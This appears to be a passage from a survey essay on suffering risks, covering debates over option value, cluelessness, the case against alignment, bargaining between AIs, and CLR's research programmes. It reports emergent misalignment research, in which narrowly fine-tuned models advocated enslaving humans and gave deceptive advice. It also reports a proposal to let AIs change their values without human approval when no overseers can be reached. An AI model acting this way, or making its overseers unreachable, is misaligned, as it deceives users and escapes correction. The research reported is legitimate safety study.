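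He also suggests that preventing the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving the best ones. A utopia needs many things to go right at once, and humanity's survival doesn't determine whose values will shape the future. A massive increase in suffering is a simpler outcome, so preventing it may take less work. But even a simple outcome can have many causes, and if s-risks could come about in a great many ways, as the Center for Reducing Suffering believes, blocking one of them achieves little.

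Chi (2024), in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, compares how good and how bad the future could get, leaving the probabilities aside. Many people think the best life is a complicated mixture of love, friendship, beauty and meaning, and would not be satisfied with a universe of drugged rats. But extreme pain seems simple. If simple experiences take less energy to produce, a civilisation could get much more suffering than happiness out of the same resources, which would make D larger than V in the formula.

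Lukas Gloor supported this in a comment. People who want real relationships would object to a utopia in which everyone lived alone in a private simulation with invented companions, so a utopia has to let minds interact. A dystopia can consist of the same solitary torment repeated endlessly, and the repetition and loneliness make it worse.

Another commenter doubted that bad things are simpler, because each complex good has an equally complex opposite. A program that simulated two enemies would be about as long as one that simulated two friends. The reply was that complex evils exist, but there is also a simple one that almost everybody considers extremely bad, and no equally simple good has the same agreement. This seems right about people's opinions, but it doesn't establish the claim about energy, because even a short program can use a lot of computing power.

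A third commenter objected that the expected amounts of happiness and suffering matter, not how bad the worst case could be. For example, if the worst future is ten times as bad as the best is good but a thousand times less likely, the best future still counts a hundred times as much in the expected total. Chi agreed with the objection, and said the post was only meant to answer people who ignore s-risks because they think the best and worst futures are equally extreme.

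### Keeping the option to stop

Some people think that uncertainty about whether the future will be good is a reason to prevent extinction. Later generations will know more, and if they conclude that the future would contain too much suffering, they can decide not to settle space, or even to end civilisation, whereas nobody can reverse extinction. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value.

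The EA Forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* (2023) replies that the option would be unavailable in the futures where it was needed. People who could reflect carefully, agree on what was best and act on it would probably have avoided the worst s-risks already. In a future that was going terribly, whoever held power would be unable or unwilling to use the option.

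Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 90 per cent chance that thoughtful people control the future and it contains 1 unit of suffering, and a 10 per cent chance that they lose control and it contains 99 units. The first case contributes 0.9 units of expected suffering and the second 9.9. Even if the thoughtful people used their option perfectly, they could remove only 0.9 of the 10.8 expected units, or one twelfth.

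Brauner and Grosse-Holz favour reducing extinction risk, but they reach the same conclusion in a passage the post quotes. They expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions about space than people would now. DiGiovanni adds that settlers might leave Earth before humanity had finished reflecting. Once light years apart, they would find it very hard to agree on anything.

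In another passage quoted in the post, Gloor says the option still raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit". Even a well-run future would contain some suffering to reduce, and later generations might discover considerations that change which risks matter most. He thinks the option can matter a lot to someone who already finds it fairly plausible that creating happy lives is very important, but not to someone who gives that view only a small chance. The post does not recommend raising the risk of extinction. It concludes that some resources should go towards making the future better if humanity survives.

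One commenter was more pessimistic and worried that even after long reflection, people might accept enormous s-risks in exchange for enormous benefits, or endorse harsh retribution. The commenter compared them to machines that want to turn the universe into paperclips and first pause to consider whether the paperclips should be green or blue. The survey on eternal punishment gives this worry some support, although it measured people's immediate opinions rather than their views after reflection.

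### Whether happiness can make up for agony

The formula gives suffering a finite weight, so it assumes that enough happiness can compensate for any amount of suffering. *The weight of suffering* (2022), a working paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, examines an argument against this assumption. It has two main premises:

- Some population of terrible lives is worse than any number of lives that are only slightly too bad to be worth living.
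- For any population of happy lives, there is some number of lives not worth living that would make the two groups together worse than nothing.

The second premise implies that adding enough slightly bad lives to any happy population, however large, makes the whole worse than an empty world. The first implies that replacing those slightly bad lives with the terrible ones makes it even worse. So no happy population can compensate for the terrible lives. The argument also needs some structural principles, for instance that replacing one part of a population with something worse makes the whole worse.

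Utilitarians can consistently hold that no amount of ordinary happiness compensates for one more case of extreme suffering. The objection that a large enough positive number outweighs any negative one applies only if all welfare is measured on a single scale. Utilitarians could instead give each outcome two scores, one for extreme suffering and one for everything else, and add up each score across individuals. They would then compare outcomes on the first score and use the second only to break ties. Everybody would still count equally.

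Such a view has to set a threshold somewhere, and cases near the threshold cause problems. Suppose one torture falls just short of it and another, very slightly worse, falls just over. On this view, we should choose the milder torture even if the other comes with a trillion times as much happiness. We should also shorten one person's extreme suffering by an hour even if doing so puts trillions of others through suffering just below the threshold. The jump is less abrupt if the happiness needed to outweigh suffering grows without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold, but that doesn't make the second case easier to accept.

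Small probabilities are a further problem. If extreme suffering always comes first, then any change in its probability, even one in a trillion, should decide every choice, including which ice cream to buy. Many people who find the two premises appealing will reject the view for this reason. They can keep most of its practical implications by saying that it takes trillions of years of bliss to compensate for a second of the worst pain. That weight is finite but vastly greater than the 100 in the example, so the case for prioritising s-risks doesn't depend on whether extreme suffering always comes first.

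### Risking some people's suffering for others' benefit

In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), Simon Knutsson, a philosopher at Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, applies the ethics of risk to the choice between extinction and s-risks. This field studies when one person may expose another to danger, and Knutsson uses it instead of adding up benefits and harms. It matters whether those in danger consent and whether they stand to gain. Knutsson also thinks it especially wrong to risk great harm for a "pure benefit", one that relieves nothing bad. For example, a driver may speed a little to get an injured person to hospital, but not to give a passenger a more intense thrill.

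Knutsson argues that trying to prevent extinction so that vast numbers of happy people can live in the future exposes future beings to a risk of extreme suffering, to which they cannot consent. He adds that the victims wouldn't have had a chance at the benefits, because a terrible future and a wonderful one would contain different individuals. He concludes that efforts to prevent extinction should generally be limited to measures, such as preventing great wars, that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering or at least don't increase it.

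Most people who want to prevent extinction also want to save the billions who would die, but saving them is not a pure benefit. Knutsson agrees that these deaths matter, but he would treat them like any other mass death. Ten billion deaths would count for more than ten million, but the end of the species would add nothing. Knutsson acknowledges that curing a young person of a fatal disease also makes later generations possible, and some of their members may suffer terribly. If this effect is a reason to restrict efforts against extinction, it is also, on a smaller scale, a reason to restrict ordinary medicine, which few people would accept.

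He expects the main objection to s-risk work to be that it takes resources from something more important, such as helping people who are suffering now. He doesn't share the objection, though he thinks current suffering should receive significant resources too.

### Cluelessness

The arguments so far assume that people can tell whether their work makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Cluelessness means being unable to say whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. In the formula, it would mean that Δp(s) has no definite value. Work on s-risks might lower the probability by 10^-8 or, if it backfired, raise it by as much, and there would be no good reason to favour any figure in between. A larger w doesn't help, because it magnifies the possible harm as much as the possible benefit.

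*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) represents this kind of uncertainty with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. One option is better than another only if it is at least as good on every probability in the range, and better on some. The paper adapts an example of Mogensen's about two charities. One provides malaria nets and saves a child, worth 10. The other grants a sick child's wish, worth 1. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance of resources running out is 30 per cent if the donor pays for the wish, but anywhere between 30 and 80 per cent if the donor pays for the nets, because saving lives may increase the population.

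The wish has an expected value of 6. The nets have an expected value between −60 and 15. Because that range includes 6, neither option is better, even though the nets save a life. Kollin and colleagues think most people would set aside the effects they are clueless about and choose the nets. The paper calls this bracketing. If future generations are left out, the nets have the higher expected value, 10 to 1.

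In the version Kollin and colleagues prefer, one finds the largest groups of beneficiaries about whom one is not clueless and bases the decision on them. This method can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone with such preferences might pay for a series of trades and end up worse off than at the start. To avoid this, Kollin and colleagues first discard any plan that would lead to such a loss, then apply the method to whole plans instead of single choices. They are not confident that this is the best way to do it.

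People are usually more clueless about the far future than about the next few years, so bracketing favours near-term causes. This result is striking because three of the paper's four authors, including DiGiovanni, were at CLR, and the fourth did part of the work there. In his 2023 guide, DiGiovanni had offered persistent states as a possible answer to cluelessness, but warned that it might be hard to tell which were more dangerous. In the 2025 paper, he and his co-authors reject that answer as insufficient. They argue that even if we knew which states were good, the routes from present actions to those states are too complicated to predict. For example, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. They also argue that there is no principled way to assign a probability to possibilities nobody has thought of.

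The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had already considered this challenge in their defence of longtermism. They don't believe that any reasonable range of probabilities would include one on which $100 spent on reducing AI risk saves only a thousandth of a life on average. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. The disagreement is central because someone whose range contains only benefits has nothing to bracket. If Kollin and colleagues are right, the challenge applies as much to preventing extinction as to reducing s-risks, and the money should go to causes such as malaria nets.

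The dispute continued in 2026, when the EA Forum held an essay competition on cluelessness. The call for entries, *Announcing*, offered up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays. Elliott Thornley won first prize for challenging the argument from unforeseen possibilities, and Magnus Vinding shared second prize for a proposal based on degrees of justification. The judges did not award the $50,000 prize, but two of the three judges, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, had co-written the bracketing paper.

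## What the authors propose to do, and how it could backfire

### Whether alignment helps

Most technical work on AI safety aims at alignment. In *The case against AI alignment* (December 2022), the LessWrong user Andrew Sauer argues that aligning an AI could make s-risks more likely. In Sauer's view, an AI with a goal unrelated to human wishes would kill people because it had no interest in them, and their suffering would end. An AI that served human wishes would have a reason to keep people alive, including those hated by the people who controlled it.

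Sauer thinks nearly everyone has somebody they would like to see suffer, or whose suffering they can ignore. Today, death limits how long anyone can be tortured. If rulers could copy minds onto computers, that limit would disappear, and an AI with fixed values could continue the torture until the stars burned out. Sauer therefore calls a machine that turns everyone into paperclips "the least horrible plausible future" and opposes any work that makes alignment more likely.

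One commenter replied that very few ordinary people in history became the worst kind of sadist, even under social pressure. The fanaticism essay's survey supports this, since no more than a quarter of respondents in any country met its test for wanting eternal punishment. But another commenter pointed out that atrocities don't need a majority of sadists. Slavery needed only some selfish people and a society that didn't care. Indifference is much more common than hatred, as factory farming shows, and this version of Sauer's argument is harder to answer.

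Other commenters hoped that an AI would follow people's considered values, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. This proposal is usually called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Sauer expects the hatreds to remain after the extrapolation. Nobody has extrapolated anyone's values this way, so neither side has much evidence.

Sauer also considers the possibility that an unaligned AI would cause suffering as a side effect of running useful programs that suffer. Sauer argues that an AI in full control would get rid of such programs, since they would dislike its plans and resist them. This is unconvincing. Farm animals resist too, and farmers keep them because the resistance is easy to contain.

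The worry was still attracting readers in 2026. In February, Matrice Jacobine linked to "Alignment to Evil", an essay on the tetraspace Substack, on both forums, and the LessWrong post had 61 points by April. The essay's title sums up Sauer's problem, that an AI can be perfectly aligned with somebody evil.

Few writers on s-risks go as far as Sauer. DiGiovanni thinks alignment would help in some ways, because an uncontrolled AI might run vast numbers of suffering computations or start conflicts. It would also give people more time to decide how to settle space. But he sees three ways in which more alignment could raise the risk:

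- An AI with ordinary human values might be especially keen to spread sentient life without preventing the suffering in it.
- A malevolent person could use a controllable AI to do far more harm.
- A partial improvement might turn a complete failure into a near miss.

He concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks, that is, to help under a wide range of assumptions.

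In *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* (2023), Lukas Gloor argues that whether alignment work raises or lowers s-risks matters less than it appears to. If altruistic researchers gave up alignment, AI companies would still try to align their products, so near misses and misuse would remain possible. Gloor also expects alignment work to affect s-risks less, on net, than measures aimed directly at them. A movement could fund both and reduce s-risks overall.

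If alignment work is equally likely to raise the risk by ten units or lower it by ten, its expected effect is zero but its actual effect is large, so a package that looks safe on average could turn out badly.

Gloor's direct measures include preventing AIs from acquiring malevolent motives, improving coordination between AIs, and designing their goals so that an error leads to something worthless rather than to torment. These measures also apply to misaligned AIs, so someone who expects alignment to fail can still work on them. They require a close understanding of advanced AI systems, which Gloor thought the s-risk community lacked. Its members had chosen the subject because s-risks would be so bad, not because they had found a way to prevent them. Gloor also warns that people who search for the worst possible scenarios tend to overestimate how likely those scenarios are.

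### Taking the war out of bargaining

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has worked on coordination between AIs for years. In December 2019, Jesse Clifton posted CLR's agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, on LessWrong in instalments. The instalments covered governance, credible commitments, peaceful bargaining, current AI designs, human overseers and the theory of rational agents. According to CLR's *Research* page, the agenda still influences CLR's priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). An SPI is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off, whatever their original strategies were.

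DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) gives an example of the problem that safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) address. Two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource, and each learns of the other's commitment too late. Their demands total 120 per cent, and neither can back down.

A small game with invented payoffs shows what an SPI would change. Each AI either yields or insists, and A's payoff comes first.

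| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A insists** | 5, 1 | −100, −100 |

Suppose the two AIs agree that if both insist, they will settle the matter in a way that gives each of them 0 points instead of −100. The other three outcomes stay the same. If each AI insists one time in ten, independently of the other, both insist one time in a hundred, and the agreement raises each AI's expected score from 1.97 points to 2.97. As long as the agreement doesn't change how often each AI insists, both gain if there is any chance that both insist, and otherwise neither loses.

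DiGiovanni describes two ways to make such a change. One is a simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as before but, if talks fail, simulate the war and honour the result. The simulation would have to leave out people modelled in enough detail to have feelings, or it would only move the suffering elsewhere. The other is a surrogate goal, in which an AI designs its successor to care about something new slightly more than about the original goal. If the successor minds losing some worthless object a little more than it minds people being tortured, a blackmailer gains more by threatening the object, and nobody gets hurt if the blackmailer carries out the threat.

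Neither method requires the parties to agree on what division is fair. This is an advantage because even very capable AIs might have incompatible ideas of fairness.

### Why an AI might still refuse

The new rules could backfire because the AIs may respond by insisting more often. If an AI's rival insists one time in ten, the AI expects 2.8 points from yielding and −5.5 from insisting under the old rules. Under the new rules, it expects 4.5 from insisting, so it should insist. If both adapt until neither can gain by changing, each insists two times in three and expects about 1.67 points, less than the 1.97 each expected when war was still possible.

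Someone who cares only about suffering might accept this, since nobody ends up with −100. But an AI that foresees the loss may refuse to take part, and then the old rules still apply. The outcome would be worse if one AI had already become more demanding. If that AI insists two times in three, and its rival has refused the new rules and still insists one time in ten, the chance of a real war rises from one in a hundred to one in fifteen.

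In a 2026 post, the Center on Long-Term Risk lists this incentive to demand more as one of three obstacles. The second is that an AI might refuse an SPI to signal aggressiveness. The third is that there are many possible SPIs, and AIs that prefer different ones would have to negotiate which to use. For example, one AI might want a failed negotiation to end in an equal split, while the other might want a simulated war that it expects to win.

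DiGiovanni proposes to address the first obstacle with participation independence, which requires an AI to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI. In the game, the AI would still insist one time in ten. Some researchers want a stricter condition, under which the AI must also make the same demands it would have made if it had known from the start that its counterpart would refuse. An AI that demands 60 per cent from everybody meets the first condition but fails the stricter one if it would have demanded only 50 per cent from a counterpart it knew would refuse. DiGiovanni leaves open whether the stricter condition is necessary.

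DiGiovanni and his colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each agent would prefer to join the same SPI. They assumed that the agents commit independently, that each can verify exactly how the other would have responded to different commitments, and that neither expects agents who refuse the SPI to bargain harder. The last two assumptions are demanding for rivals who distrust each other. DiGiovanni also reports that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

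DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably adopt SPIs without anyone's help. CLR's work is meant for cases where an early mistake rules them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and expects this to add very little risk of misalignment. Safety teams may disagree, since an AI that wanted to escape control would have a reason to make its overseers unreachable.

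### Malicious characters in language models

CLR's other main programme concerns personas, the characters that a language model can take on. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes malicious personas as a failure of alignment that is especially worrying for s-risks. As in CLR's earlier work on spite, the reason is that a malicious AI, unlike an indifferent one, might want victims.

The best-known result is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley, Niels Warncke and colleagues describe in a 2026 *Nature* paper whose abstract appears on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page. They trained language models on one narrow task, writing insecure code, and then asked them about unrelated matters. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave malicious advice or were deceptive. The effect appeared in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,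 and as many as 50 per cent of answers were misaligned.

In a control in the team's 2025 paper on the same effect, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. This suggests the models that became misaligned were learning something about the kind of character who would secretly give a user bad code, and not just how to write it. Anders Cairns Woodruff later found a weaker effect without any harmful training material. After training on expressions of unpopular taste in music and architecture, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time on average.

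In 2025, Daniel Tan, Woodruff and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove it when they test the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction that it always speaks Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model wrote in capitals but in English. Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so training changes the model's general character less. The method also reduced emergent misalignment from narrow training.

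Follow-up work in 2026 found that prompts similar to the instruction can still bring out the unwanted trait, and that the wanted one may become weaker under ordinary prompts. Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues had more success when they trained the model on some safe examples under varied, ordinary prompts. Safe examples making up 5 per cent of the data were enough if repeated until they filled a quarter of the training.

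All these experiments measure the behaviour of present models. None of them measures suffering or shows a lasting wish to hurt anyone, and according to the 2025 paper, the trained models were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. The results make one step in the s-risk argument more plausible by showing that training for a narrow purpose can produce a broadly malicious character that nobody intended. CLR has also studied whether training AIs on zero-sum games makes them spiteful in other settings. This would test the weakest step in the argument about spite, but CLR had not published the results when it wrote its 2025 review.

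### Staff and money

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is trying to do all this with a small team that has changed a lot. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director, but Taylor left in August, and Warncke now leads the empirical research. CLR asked donors for $400,000 for 2026 to hire one to three empirical researchers, a conceptual researcher and a community coordinator, to pay for computing, and to keep twelve months of reserves.

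According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) most recent progress report, *Summer Update 2026*, one researcher had joined the team and Tan had gone on a sabbatical that might become permanent. The persona programme was about to narrow its focus to malevolent personas. Six of the eight summer fellows were working on personas and only one on SPIs, where "very limited capacity" was holding back progress. CLR planned a four-week online course in August to find more people for that work. Its *Transparency* page lists institutional funders including Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Community Foundation Ireland and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

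### Changing values and institutions

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) takes a broader approach, and some of its writers have questioned the focus on AI. Magnus Vinding's *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018) responds paragraph by paragraph to an essay by Gloor. Vinding and others at CRS have since written about suffering-focused ethics and about political reforms that would make compromise easier.

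The case for this approach starts from DiGiovanni's observation that no s-risk can happen if the people or machines with most of the power are determined to prevent it. Getting more people to care about severe suffering would reduce every kind of s-risk, including those nobody has thought of. Even if such people remained a minority, better institutions could help by letting them trade votes on other matters for protection of animals or digital minds.

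DiGiovanni also describes how these efforts could go wrong. Promoting one set of values may provoke others to promote theirs, so both sides waste their money. Converts to suffering-focused views might try to minimise suffering by whatever means seem best to them, based on a poor model of the world. Persuading people to care about more kinds of beings could lead later generations to create huge numbers of those beings, some with miserable lives. This wider concern could also make a near miss worse, because an AI that got the goal wrong would get it wrong for every creature it had learned to care about. He therefore favours arguments that open-minded people would welcome even if they reached different conclusions.

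In a March 2025 post on the EA Forum, Teo Ajantaival, another writer on suffering-focused ethics, called for "positive common-ground proxies", which are aims that stand in for reducing s-risks and that people with other values also want. Lower political polarisation would qualify, though far more people already work on it than on s-risks.

CRS also teaches. It opened applications for an introductory fellowship on s-risks in December 2025 and later extended the deadline to January.

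Gloor thinks that values and culture may be easier to influence than the design of future AIs, and that this work requires less technical training. But the work has a lasting effect only if humans stay in control. CRS's programme therefore depends partly on alignment succeeding, which may itself increase some s-risks.

### Whether to talk about it openly

People who propose teaching and advocacy assume that it is good for more people to understand the problem. Thane Ruthenis disagrees in *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* (December 2022). An exfohazard is information that leads to bad outcomes if a large part of society knows it.

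Ruthenis thinks an accidental hell is very unlikely. Describing a perfect world to an AI would take many thousands of bits, and describing a hell would take about as many, since it is the same description with the sign reversed. Developers who could build one could almost certainly build the other. Developers with much worse tools would get an AI with more or less random goals, which would kill everyone quickly. On this view, the danger is that somebody would choose the hell, or something close to it. Ruthenis gives little weight here to near misses such as a reversed sign.

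Ruthenis does not trust governments, the public or most powerful people with the choice, and would hide from them the idea that an aligned AI could impose anyone's values on the future. Campaigners could still tell the public that more capable AI is dangerous, which might be enough to win regulation. Ruthenis would also talk to the heads of AI companies. Ruthenis would leave the final decision to a small group of altruistic and philosophically minded people, probably from the LessWrong community, and admits that this sounds like a supervillain's plan.

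A commenter replied that the real task is to prevent any single moment of total control, which Ruthenis thought might be even harder than aligning an AI. The fanaticism essay proposes preventing coups that use AI, and DiGiovanni wants stronger checks and balances inside AI companies. Secrecy would make prevention harder still, because lawmakers and employees have little reason to support such measures unless they understand that whoever controls a powerful AI might be able to impose their values on everyone else.

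Kat Woods defended open discussion of s-risks in a December 2025 EA Forum post, "ASI Already Knows About Torture". The title responds to the fear that writing about torture might give a superintelligence the idea. Torture already appears many times in the human writing that an AI is trained on, so silence about s-risks would not hide it. Ruthenis instead fears what people would do once they understood what an AI could do for them.
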